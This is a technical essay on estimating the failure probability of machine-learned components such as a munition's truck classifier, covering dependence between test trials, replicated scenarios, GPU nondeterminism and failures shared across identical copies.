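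Carmakers call such errors output insufficiencies. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, lists them beside systematic errors and random hardware errors. Its introduction assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, the existing standard for faults in car electronics, and functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Under this scheme, a memory chip that flips a bit is a random hardware error, a bug in the code that runs the network is a systematic error, and a classifier that computes everything correctly but labels the truck a bus has an output insufficiency. A worked example on traffic-sign recognition from BSI, Britain's national standards body, follows the same division, covering the learned component's insufficiencies and leaving hardware failures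 and platform faults to other work.

The new category changes how engineers deal with the error, but the error is no more random than before. An output insufficiency still comes close to the old definition of a systematic failure. Engineers usually address systematic failures with rules for careful development. These rules cannot remove all of a classifier's mistakes, so a separate category gives engineers a reason to measure the mistakes that remain. ISO does not prescribe a rate. It holds that AI applications vary too widely for detailed requirements and asks each project to make its own argument for safety.

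ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision, and the series of specifications that will succeed TR 5469 is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a volume of worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the methods of IEC 61508 cannot handle the inner workings of learned software. Statistical techniques could in theory be used on it, he writes, but they remain controversial for safety-related software. He also objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a model that answers queries and makes predictions, which does not fit a controller. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network helped turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and the aircraft's response became part of the network's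 next input. This loop limits held-out testing even if engineers freeze the weights. A supplier can test a truck classifier on 5,000 stored pictures and count the mistakes, but a stored flight record can't show how a different autopilot would have flown, because the first command that differed would have put the aircraft somewhere else.

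## Whether successive trials are independent

The supplier's interval for the truck classifier, 0.74 to 1.32 per cent, assumes that the 5,000 pictures are independent draws. The figure of 4,603 failure-free demands for a reactor depends on the same assumption, and the four positions take different views of it.

Daniels and Tudor reject independence for most software because it stores information between runs. They call such software worse than a biased coin, because its bias can change from one trial to the next. If a program enters an infinite loop, every later run fails until somebody resets it. Ladkin attributes this dependence to how a trial is defined, since resetting the memory before each run removes it. Littlewood and Strigini accept independence for reactors, where demands are rare, but not for all systems.

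An assessor who treats probability as a measure of ignorance, and who is unsure whether the trials are independent, can assign a probability to that too. Machine-learning engineers usually justify assuming independence by how they sampled the test images. Images drawn at random from a pool are independent samples of that pool, but if the pool consists of frames from a few videos, they are not independent samples of scenes on the road.

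Researchers who study programs that run in a repeating cycle have doubted for decades that successive trials are independent. In *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) called the assumption of independence "often false" and warned that it could distort predictions significantly. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) wrote that much of the published work still did not seriously address the problem.

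### Why failures cluster

The inputs to a component usually change gradually. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues describe the physical readings that reach a control program as following a "trajectory" through the input space. If failing inputs lie side by side, a trajectory that enters the failure region takes some time to leave it. A truck covered in netting looks almost the same from one camera frame to the next as it drives past, so a classifier that calls it a bus in one frame will probably do so in the next. Littlewood and Strigini add that failures can cluster even when the failing inputs are not adjacent, because some situations are harder for designers to handle correctly, and a failure is a sign that the system has entered one of them.

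Stored state can also make successive trials dependent. A failure may corrupt a stored value that the next run uses, or it may be a sign that the value was already corrupt. A computer that fails because it is overloaded is likely to still be overloaded a moment later.

A classifier that handles one frame at a time has no memory, but its failures on the netted truck still cluster because the truck stays in view. The exception Daniels and Tudor made for logic without memory is therefore too broad. Ladkin's reset doesn't help either, because the classifier has no state to reset.

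One minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, but it may be only one trial. Suppose a tester films ten trucks for a minute each, and the classifier misreads the only netted one throughout. It gets 1,800 of the 18,000 frames wrong, or 10 per cent. If the frames were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 9.6 to 10.4 per cent. If the tester counts ten encounters with one failure, the estimate is still 10 per cent, but the interval is 0.25 to 44.5 per cent. The wider interval is the appropriate one, because film of only one netted truck gives almost no evidence of how common such trucks are.

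A minute can also contain more than one trial. If a truck drives out of shadow, or a drone circles it, the last frame may have little in common with the first. The number of trials then lies between one and 1,800, and the frame count alone does not determine it.

It also depends on what counts as a failure. Bondavalli and colleagues point out that a controlled system can usually tolerate short bursts of errors, so engineers should define its failure over several cycles of the program. Littlewood and Strigini give three versions of a spacecraft:

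- If each failed cycle costs one photograph, the owner needs the average failure rate.
- If a single failed cycle ends the mission, the owner needs the time until the first burst begins.
- If the craft can coast through a short burst, the owner needs to know both how often bursts come and how long they last.

A weapon that acts on the majority label over one second would be in the last group. It could still act correctly with one wrong frame in thirty, but not with thirty in a row.

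### Two numbers instead of one

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It describes a series of demands with two numbers. The failure frequency x is the probability that any given demand fails, and the dependence λ is the probability that a demand fails if the previous one failed.

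These two numbers also fix the chance q that a failure follows a success. The overall share of failures has to stay at x, and a failure on the next demand can follow either a failure or a success on this one, so x = xλ + (1 − x)q. Solving for q gives

q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

For n demands without a failure, the first must succeed, which has probability 1 − x, and then each of the other n − 1 must succeed after a success:

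L = (1 − x) × (1 − q)^(n−1)

If λ equals x, a failure does not change the probability of failure on the next demand, and the formula becomes (1 − x)^n, as for a Bernoulli process. If λ is greater than x, failures and successes both cluster.

Suppose a buyer requires a failure probability below one in a thousand, and a component's true probability is exactly one in a thousand. If the trials are independent, the component has a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,603 demands without a failure. If instead the probability of a failure right after another failure, λ, is 0.9, then the probability of a failure right after a success, q, is about one in 10,000, and the chance of passing rises to about 63 per cent. The component still fails on one demand in a thousand on average, but its failures come in runs that average ten demands and are about 10,000 demands apart, so a test of 4,603 demands will often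 fall between two runs.

| λ | Average run of failures | Chance of passing 4,603 demands | Clean demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 1% | 4,603 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | about 9,200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% | about 46,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95% | about 460,000 |
| 1 | never ends | 99.9% | no number is enough |

With λ at 0.9, the 4,603 clean demands are worth about 460 independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. The problem is worse in video. If misread trucks stay in view for a minute on average, wrong frames come in runs of about 1,800. A team that tests 4,603 frames has then watched about two and a half minutes of film, and would pass the unacceptable classifier 99.6 per cent of the time. The team would need about 8.3 million clean frames, or 77 hours of film. That is about 4,600 separate minutes, so counting frames instead of encounters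 saves no testing.

Clustering in the field has the opposite effect on some predictions. On road A, where the failure probability is 1 per cent, the chance of 100 demands without a failure was 37 per cent. If the failures cluster with λ at 0.9, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, because the same number of failures falls into fewer stretches. According to Littlewood and Strigini, positive dependence in the tests makes the estimated failure probability too optimistic, while positive dependence in the field makes a prediction of failure-free operation too pessimistic, provided the estimate of failures per run was right. When both are present, the prediction can err either way.

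### When clean tests lower confidence

An assessor seldom knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor express doubt about independence as a probability that the trials are positively or negatively dependent. They then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that probability. This extends the conservative method of reporting the worst result any prior allows.

Their worked analysis resembles the assessment of Sizewell B. The claim is that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, the target for the plant's hard-wired secondary system. Three imaginary assessors start with different priors. Each prior has a mean failure probability of one in 10,000, but the assessors are initially 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that the system meets the claim. Each gives a 5 per cent chance that the trials are positively dependent and a 5 per cent chance that they are negatively dependent.

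At first the doubt has little effect, and the conservative confidence rises with each clean demand almost as fast as the ordinary figure. Later, the ordinary figure keeps rising towards certainty, while the conservative one rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero. The two figures stay close longest for the most confident assessor. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall eventually happens for any prior of this kind, however small the doubt about positive dependence.

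A formula from Salako and Zhao's later paper shows why. As before, θ is the belief that the system meets a strict goal ε, and b is the limit that the buyer cares about. If φ is the belief in positive dependence, the least confidence after n clean demands is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

The last term does not depend on n. It represents a system whose failure probability is just above the limit and whose trials are perfectly dependent, so that it fails either every time or never. Such a system has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing the first demand, and if it does, it will pass all the rest. Every other term shrinks as demands without a failure accumulate, including the one for a good system, because even a component that fails once in 100,000 demands would be unlikely to complete a million without failing.

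The next table uses a limit of one in 10,000 and a 75 per cent belief that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, both from an example in the later paper. It adds a 5 per cent belief in positive dependence. In the last column, the 75 per cent is instead a belief that the software has no faults.

| Clean demands | Independence assumed | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
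| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

The fall in confidence does not occur if the software may be perfect, because a fault-free program can handle any number of demands without failing. Confidence still stops rising at 94 per cent, because further failure-free demands cannot distinguish a perfect program from one whose outcomes are perfectly dependent. A buyer who wants more confidence needs another kind of evidence.

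Salako and Zhao describe ordinary causes of perfect dependence. The test demands may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce an input from the failure region, or the check on the answers may miss real failures. In each case, a test team would see an unbroken run of successes. An assessor of an image classifier should be especially suspicious of a very long clean record, because classifiers make mistakes and a test that never finds one is probably flawed.

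In the model, though, the chance of a failure on the next demand does not rise as confidence falls, because a perfectly dependent system that has just succeeded is certain to succeed again. The danger comes when a new sequence starts, for example when the component moves from the test rig to the field and meets demands that the rig never produced. Salako and Zhao suggest that other measures, such as the probability of future failure-free operation, may respond differently to doubts about independence.

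The size of the effect also depends on how strong a dependence the assessor considers possible. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean tests support a limit of 4.7 in 100,000 at 99 per cent confidence if the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of only 0.35 per cent, that limit weakens to one in ten. This happens because the method allows λ to be as high as 1. If the assessor in the table could show that λ is no higher than 0.8, a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would start a run of failures about once in 50,000 demands, while the good system fails once in 100,000. Each further clean demand would then favour the good system, and confidence would keep rising. Doubt about negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect, because a long clean record is evidence against it.

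### Why a few failures can help

In the later paper Salako and Zhao also consider self-driving cars, with a limit of one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the average for American drivers. The doubting assessor's confidence eventually falls if the cars never have a fatal event, as it does for the reactor, but approaches certainty if they have a few isolated ones followed by a very long run without any.

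Perfect dependence between trials, the pessimistic explanation, is consistent with any number of failure-free demands. One failure with successes on either side rules it out, because a perfectly dependent system would have kept failing. In the Klotz model, the probability of a single failure in the middle of n demands is x(1 − λ)²(1 − q)^(n−3), which is zero when λ is 1.

Each further failure greatly increases the testing needed to reach the same confidence, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. In some cases no amount of testing is enough. Suppose the few failures are isolated, and the assessor believes in positive dependence at least as strongly as they believe that the system meets the strict goal. The worst prior can then attach all the belief in a good system to perfect dependence, which the isolated failures rule out, so the conservative confidence stays at zero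 however much testing follows. The same happens when the failures are consecutive and the assessor's belief in negative dependence is at least as strong as their belief that the system meets the goal.

A tester can learn some of what a fatal crash would reveal without waiting for one. Running a copy of the component with a known fault through the same rig shows whether the rig can register a failure. This can expose a faulty check on the answers, but not demands that are too easy. A classifier's minor mistakes, such as calling a van a car, also show whether mistakes come singly or in runs, long before anyone sees a dangerous one.

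### Remedies and what they cost

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to choose a trial long enough for successive trials to be independent in real use. For a spacecraft this may be a whole phase of a mission, and for the truck classifier one vehicle's passage through the camera's view. Longer trials produce a smaller sample. A team that films 20 new vehicles a day needs about 230 days to collect 4,603 encounters, but it can collect 4,603 frames within a morning. Longer trials also carry a risk that Littlewood and Strigini describe for missions. If some missions have a high failure rate and others a low one, and nobody knows why, a few long tests may all come from missions with the low rate, so they would rather run many different missions.

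Resetting the component between trials removes dependence through stored state, and it takes little time when the component restarts quickly. But the test then covers only what happens shortly after a restart. A team that restarted a Patriot battery before every test target would never have found the fault at Dhahran. Littlewood and Strigini point out that resetting the stored values helps make trials independent, but realistic trials need starting values like those that build up in use. Their example is a telephone exchange, where the best way to reach a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while.

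A restart may not reset everything. Ladkin and Littlewood pass on an observation that Linux leaves part of its working memory unchanged when it starts up, because it uses the leftover contents to seed its random-number generator. In one story, somebody tried to fix this by setting that memory to zero, and the generator stopped working properly.

Testers can also take demands from widely separated points in a long run. In the Klotz model with λ at 0.9, the correlation between two demands drops below 1 per cent when they are 44 demands apart. Keeping one demand in 44 leaves 105 of the original 4,603, although the full set gave about as much information as 460 independent demands. Discarding data makes sense mainly when checking each answer takes most of the effort, as when people have to label every picture.

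For a component that runs continuously, Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting bursts of failures instead of individual failures. If bursts are far apart, their starting times follow a Poisson process closely enough for the usual formulas to work. The resulting burst rate suits a weapon that cannot survive even one burst, but it doesn't measure how long each burst lasts.

The last option is to keep every demand and estimate λ, which is possible only if the test produces some failures. Suppose that a test produces 20 failures in two runs of ten. Eighteen of the 20 were followed by another failure, so the estimate of λ is 0.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 0.99. The component with a failure probability of one in a thousand would then need between about 15,000 and 370,000 demands without a failure for 99 per cent confidence. Tests of reactor protection systems usually produce no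 failures, so they give no estimate of λ.

The Klotz model is also simpler than most real dependence, because each result depends only on the one before it and λ stays constant. Salako and Zhao note that it cannot represent conditions that recur at certain times or places, such as seasonal bad weather on part of a flight path. An estimate of λ from successive frames indicates how long one truck stays misread, but not whether a foggy week will cause failures in hundreds of separate encounters.

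### Evidence that would settle it for one system

If a component fails in testing and the results have been kept in order, the team can check for independence largely by counting consecutive failures. Suppose a classifier fails on 50 of 5,000 successive encounters. If the encounters are independent, on average about half a failure will come directly after another. Five such pairs would then have a chance of about one in 6,000, and finding them would show that the team had defined the trial too narrowly. Finding none would put λ below about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and dependence that weak between neighbouring encounters reduces the value of the test by only about 5 per cent. The team should also compare whole days and sites, because a failure rate five times higher on wet days can still produce few consecutive failures.

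Stored state can be checked more directly, because the component is deterministic. A tester can replay the recorded encounters in a different order and compare each encounter's output with the original. If any output changes, state is carrying over from one encounter to the next. If none changes, any remaining dependence comes from the inputs, at least for the run lengths and orders tested. Replay does not work for a controller, because its outputs affect its next input, so the whole flight has to be the trial.

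If a component has never failed, there are no failures from which to test whether its trials are independent, so the assessor has to argue from how the system works. The argument for independence is fairly strong at a reactor, where there are long gaps between real demands and resets between simulated ones. A seeker following one vehicle down a smoky road has no such gaps between frames, so its makers would need to show what separates one encounter from the next.

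## What repeating the same scenario shows

Test teams often run one scenario, or described test situation, many times because repeating it takes far less work than setting up another. Each further run is a replicate. The value of fifty replicates as evidence depends on how much changes from one run to the next.

### Replaying a stored picture

If a tester loads one photograph of a truck into the frozen classifier 1,000 times and gets the right label every time, the test contains only one observation, because the last 999 runs had to agree with the first. A thousand demands drawn from the road and all handled correctly would support a failure probability below 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while a single correct result supports only a failure probability below 95 per cent.

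Statisticians follow the same rule when they plan runs of computer simulations. Sacks, Welch and colleagues note in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* that rerunning such a program on the same inputs gives identical observations. A chemist repeats a laboratory measurement to average out its error, but a simulation often has no such error. The method in *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989) therefore has zero prediction error at any input already run, so the planner chooses new inputs.

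Researchers used nine runs of a model of propane breaking down in heat to predict its output for other values of two uncertain reaction rates. They placed the runs to keep the expected error low across the whole range, then checked their predictions against a grid of 10,201 runs. Their squared error was 8 to 10 times smaller than that of a conventional three-by-three grid with ordinary curve fitting. It helped that the model's output changes smoothly, which makes each run informative about nearby inputs. A classifier's labels don't change smoothly, so a tester can infer less from neighbouring pictures and needs even more new ones.

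### Fifty passes on a test range

When a team repeats a test outdoors, the classifier receives a different input each time. Suppose the team drives a truck past a camera 50 times on a test range and records one label per pass. The sun moves during the afternoon, the driver takes a slightly different line, and the sensor adds new noise to every picture. The labels can therefore differ even though the classifier is deterministic. The camera alone can have a considerable effect. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a 6 per cent difference in accuracy when researchers considered the whole path from camera noise through image processing to label.

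But all 50 pictures come from a small neighbourhood of inputs. Every pass fails if the whole neighbourhood lies in the failure region, and every pass succeeds if none of it does. The results vary only when the failure region covers part of the neighbourhood but not all of it.

To put a number on this, let pᵢ be the chance of failure on one run of scenario i, and p the average over all the scenarios that might come up. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

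p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is the variance between scenarios and the second is the variance within them. ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, and it is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Suppose that in 11 of every 100 scenarios the classifier misreads the truck on 91 per cent of runs, and that in the other 89 it never does. The overall failure probability is then about 10 per cent. The total variance is 0.090, of which 0.081 lies between scenarios, so ρ is 0.9.

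If the team runs k scenarios m times each, the variance of its estimated failure rate is

[p(1 − p) / k] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Extra runs shrink only the last term. An estimate from n independent trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n = mk / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and a ρ of 0.9, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 22 independent trials (1,000 divided by 45.1). The standard error of the 10 per cent estimate is then 6.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent trials. The next table shows different ways of dividing 1,000 runs.

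| Scenarios × runs of each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 (exact replay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 × 5 | 714 | 333 | 217 | 200 |
| 100 × 10 | 526 | 182 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 × 50 | 169 | 39 | 22 | 20 |
| 1 × 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Running the 20 scenarios a million times each would still leave the effective sample size at 22. In this example, a test without failures is also equivalent to 22 independent trials. The classifier that fails 10 per cent of the time passes all 1,000 runs if none of the 20 scenarios is one of the bad kind, which has a probability of 0.89^20, or about 10 per cent. It would have about the same chance of passing 22 independent trials.

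The formula assumes that the 20 scenarios are independent draws from the operational profile. If the team filmed them all in one dry week on one range, the scenarios share the same season, ground and camera. If results cluster by day or site, the effective sample size is even smaller.

Reruns that take little effort don't justify running each scenario many times. If setting up a scenario takes C times as much effort as one run, the best number of runs per scenario for estimating the overall rate is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If setup takes as much effort as 100 runs and ρ is 0.9, that is about three. The effort needed for 20 scenarios of 50 runs would cover 29 scenarios of three runs. The 29 scenarios are worth about 31 independent trials, compared with 22 for the 20 scenarios.

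### Do fielded models give the same output every time?

The argument about replay assumes that the same input always produces the same output. In practice this depends on the computer as well as the weights, because computers keep only a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers, which should sum to zero, in 10,000 random orders.

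A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small cores. Most of the routines that neural networks use when running add the numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got results identical to the last bit. The order does change with the type of processor, the library that does the arithmetic, and the size of the batch, which is the group of inputs that the GPU processes together. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same dependence on the batch in image generators.

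Several teams have recently measured the effect on finished models:

- Thinking Machines sent one question to a language model 1,000 times, with the setting that always picks the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word).
- Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, gave test problems to three language models on three types of GPU, with the same setting.
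- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, put ordinary medical questions to a language model, once in its standard setup and once split across two GPUs.
- Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on Raspberry Pi computers, which are closer to the processors inside small devices. They changed only the arithmetic library.
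- *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) compares an object detector's new output with stored output from an earlier study.

| Measurement | What changed between runs | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Other requests on the server | 80 different texts in 1,000 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Type of GPU | Text for 31% to 100% of problems |
| Cooper and colleagues | Batches on the same type of GPU | Up to 25% of paired texts |
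| Wang and colleagues | One processor or two | 25% to 46% of answers |
| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | Arithmetic library | Scores for all 1,000 pictures, but no labels |
| *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* | Batch size, and a half-pixel shift in the stored positions | 2.6% of detections |

In the detector study, the model's output was bit-for-bit identical when nothing else changed. The unmatched 2.6 per cent still exceeded the study's preset limit of 1 per cent.

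Some variation that looks random comes from an input that nobody recorded. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the day's date, so the model's input changed when a test run continued past midnight. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6 per cent between GPU types, which looked like a hardware effect until they fixed the date. The calendar program that fails on 29 February has the same kind of hidden input.

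Designers can also remove the effect. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their classifier to 8-bit whole numbers, a common step for small devices, and all its outputs were identical to the last byte on every device and library. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order unless an intermediate total exceeds its limit, which can happen on some PC processors. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines that depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts came out the same, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

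Some software also varies between runs because it uses random numbers on purpose. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to find good assignments, so it may send different lifts in two runs of the same test. These random choices repeat if the tester fixes the seed.

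Timing is harder to control. When several programs run at once, a controller may read its sensor a few milliseconds earlier in one run than in another. This can lead it to issue a slightly different command, which then changes every later reading. Simulators can also vary between runs. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, to be potentially inconsistent between runs because of bugs and the graphics engine. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in a scene, so two runs of the same scenario may contain different traffic.

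Physical faults can also flip bits in a chip. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes injecting errors into the hardware that runs neural networks. With 16 errors in one run, an object detector's accuracy score fell by 8.95 per cent, and about 70 per cent of its results contained some deviation. The experiment measures how vulnerable the detector is to these errors but doesn't measure how often bits flip in service.

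### Why small differences rarely change a label

A rounding difference changes a classifier's label only if it is larger than the gap between the top two scores. If "truck" scores 0.90 and "bus" 0.05, a change in the sixth decimal place does not affect the label. If they score 0.4000003 and 0.4000001, the same change might switch it.

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two most probable tokens, and the size of the rounding differences, at 2.6 million points where a language model chose its next token. At a typical point, the top token was at least 50 times as probable as the second. At about 1 per cent of points it was no more than about 10 per cent more probable, and at one point in 10,000 the difference was about 0.1 per cent. For small gaps, the share of points where rounding could change the chosen token was proportional to the size of the rounding differences. Making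 those differences ten times smaller would therefore reduce the number of changes to about a tenth, but would not eliminate them.

In Thinking Machines' test, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding can change any of the hundreds of choices in a long text, and one changed word alters what follows. If each choice had a 0.3 per cent chance of changing, a text of 300 choices would change about 59 per cent of the time. An image classifier makes only one choice per picture, so its chance would stay at 0.3 per cent, which helps explain why no labels changed in 1,000 pictures. If the pictures were a fair sample, that result supports a rate of changed labels below 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

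A deliberate search can find inputs with close scores. Wang and colleagues searched for small alterations to medical images that left the label correct on one processor but made it wrong on several others. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they succeeded with 21 to 27 per cent of the images. They had full access to both versions of the model and adjusted the pixels step by step, so the figures do not show how often such images occur by chance. The figures still matter to weapon designers, because an enemy also chooses inputs.

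### Is this the missing randomness?

Daniels and Tudor object that no physical process causes software failures. Bit errors are a physical process that can cause them, but they are random hardware failures. They justify a failure rate only for the chip, which would have one whatever program it ran.

Rounding differences are a weaker candidate. Thinking Machines point out that the server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, and random only to a user who cannot see the other requests. The input-stream argument applies here too, with the batch as part of the demand.

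Neither effect explains the supplier's 1 per cent. The classifier would label the netted truck a bus by a wide margin on any processor and in any batch. If the supplier repeated the test of 5,000 pictures on another chip, most or all of the 50 mistakes would be the same. To allow for the variation, an assessor can replace I(x) in the formula for the failure probability per demand with the chance of failure on input x. That chance is 0 or 1 for nearly every picture, so the total hardly changes. The variation still counts against the claim that reliability must be 1 or 0, since on a few pictures the same program in the same weapon may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

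### What replicates are good for

Exact replay is the right way to check that a change has done no harm. When a supplier moves the classifier to a new processor or updates a library, it can run the classifier on the same 5,000 recorded pictures before and after the change and compare the outputs one by one. Comparing only the error rates would miss a case where ten labels became wrong and ten others became right. The weights have not changed, so each changed label needs an explanation. With 8-bit arithmetic, the supplier can usually require the outputs to be identical byte for byte.

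Running a whole system repeatedly can reveal timing faults, but it takes many runs. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, 50 runs have only a 39 per cent chance of catching it, and about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. The 100 or so clean repeats of the missed shutdown signal on the Idaho test loop show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure per run of that case is below about 3 per cent, but they don't rule out a timing fault.

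Repeating a scenario also shows how close it lies to the edge of the failure region. If a truck passes the camera 50 times and the classifier misreads it 25 times, small changes in light or angle are deciding the result, and the team can vary each one deliberately to find out which matters. Fifty correct readings show only that the classifier is safe under conditions like those sampled that afternoon. The same scene at dusk may lie wholly inside the failure region.

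The order of the results matters too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that vary because each run is an independent draw from tests that vary because earlier runs affect later ones. It suggests the turning point test, which counts the peaks and troughs in the sequence of results. In 50 independent scores, about 32 should be higher or lower than both their neighbours, and fewer than 26 or so would suggest that each score depends on the one before. The test needs the classifier's scores, because too many neighbouring pass/fail results are equal. It can also miss a slow drift, such as from a camera warming up, so the team should also plot the scores against time.

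### How a test report should count them

Suppose the team runs its 20 scenarios 50 times each and records 91 failures, 46 in one scenario and 45 in another. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a failure rate of 9.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 11 per cent. But the estimated correlation within scenarios (ρ) is 0.90, which reduces the effective sample size to 22. Counting scenarios instead, two of the 20 had failures, which gives an interval from 1.2 to 31.7 per cent. This wider interval is the one to use for predicting performance in new situations.

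A test without failures gives no estimate of ρ, so it is safest to count each scenario once. If twenty scenarios produce no failures, the team can claim a failure probability below about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, however many times it ran each one.

The report should therefore list the scenarios, how the team chose them, and the number of runs and failures for each. It should also record the processor, library, precision and batch size that the component actually used, which may differ from what the team requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested one arithmetic library, got another without any error message, and had to exclude those runs. In the detector study, a setting left over from earlier measurements meant that the test pictures went through lower-precision arithmetic than the training pictures.

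Teams estimating a failure probability should not drop scenarios that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because doing so would hide real failures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1 to 5 per cent of simulated driving tests that behaved this way, which is reasonable for building a clean dataset. But if 3 per cent of the scenarios fail half the time, leaving them out removes 1.5 percentage points from the estimated failure probability, more than the supplier's whole error rate.

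## Failures shared by all identical copies

Identical copies of a classifier fail on the same pictures, so how many fail at once depends on the pictures they receive. An army that buys 100 munitions with the same classifier therefore needs to know how widely the number of failures can vary, as well as the average.

If 100 identical copies each handle one picture, with a failure probability of 1 per cent per demand, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or one. This holds whether the pictures are unrelated or all the same, because expected values add even when the events are dependent. The standard deviation, however, is ten times larger when the copies share a picture. With unrelated pictures, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, whose standard deviation is √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1. With one shared picture, the number of failures is either 0 or 100, and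 the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10.

| Pictures received | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance that no copy fails | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated pictures | 1 | 1.0 | 37% | under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10^200 |
| Ten pictures, each reaching ten copies | 1 | 3.1 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 10^20 |
| One picture reaching every copy | 1 | 9.9 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

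If this happened every day for 1,000 days, the fleet would have about 1,000 failures in either case. With unrelated pictures, at least one copy would fail on about 630 of the days, and more than five would seldom fail on the same day, so a commander could plan for the losses. With one shared picture a day, no copy would fail on about 990 days, and the whole fleet would fail on the other ten. An inspector who checked the record after two months would more likely than not find no failures.

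Two seekers approaching the same truck don't receive exactly the same numbers, since they look from different angles. They are like replicates of one scenario, so the earlier formula for repeated runs applies. Written for the number of failures among n copies, the variance is

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is now the correlation between two copies' outcomes. With a ρ of 0.9, the standard deviation for 100 copies is 9.4, almost as high as for identical pictures. Weak correlation matters more as the fleet grows. With a ρ of only 0.1 and 1,000 copies, the expected number of failures is ten and the standard deviation is about 32, compared with 3 for unrelated pictures.

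### A second shot at the same truck

Planners often fire several munitions at one target so that a single failure doesn't matter. If each munition fails 1 per cent of the time, the usual calculation puts the chance of two both failing at 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and of four all failing at one in 100 million. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the first munition misidentifies a truck under netting, an identical second munition receives nearly the same picture, and its chance of failing is close to 1 instead of 0.01.

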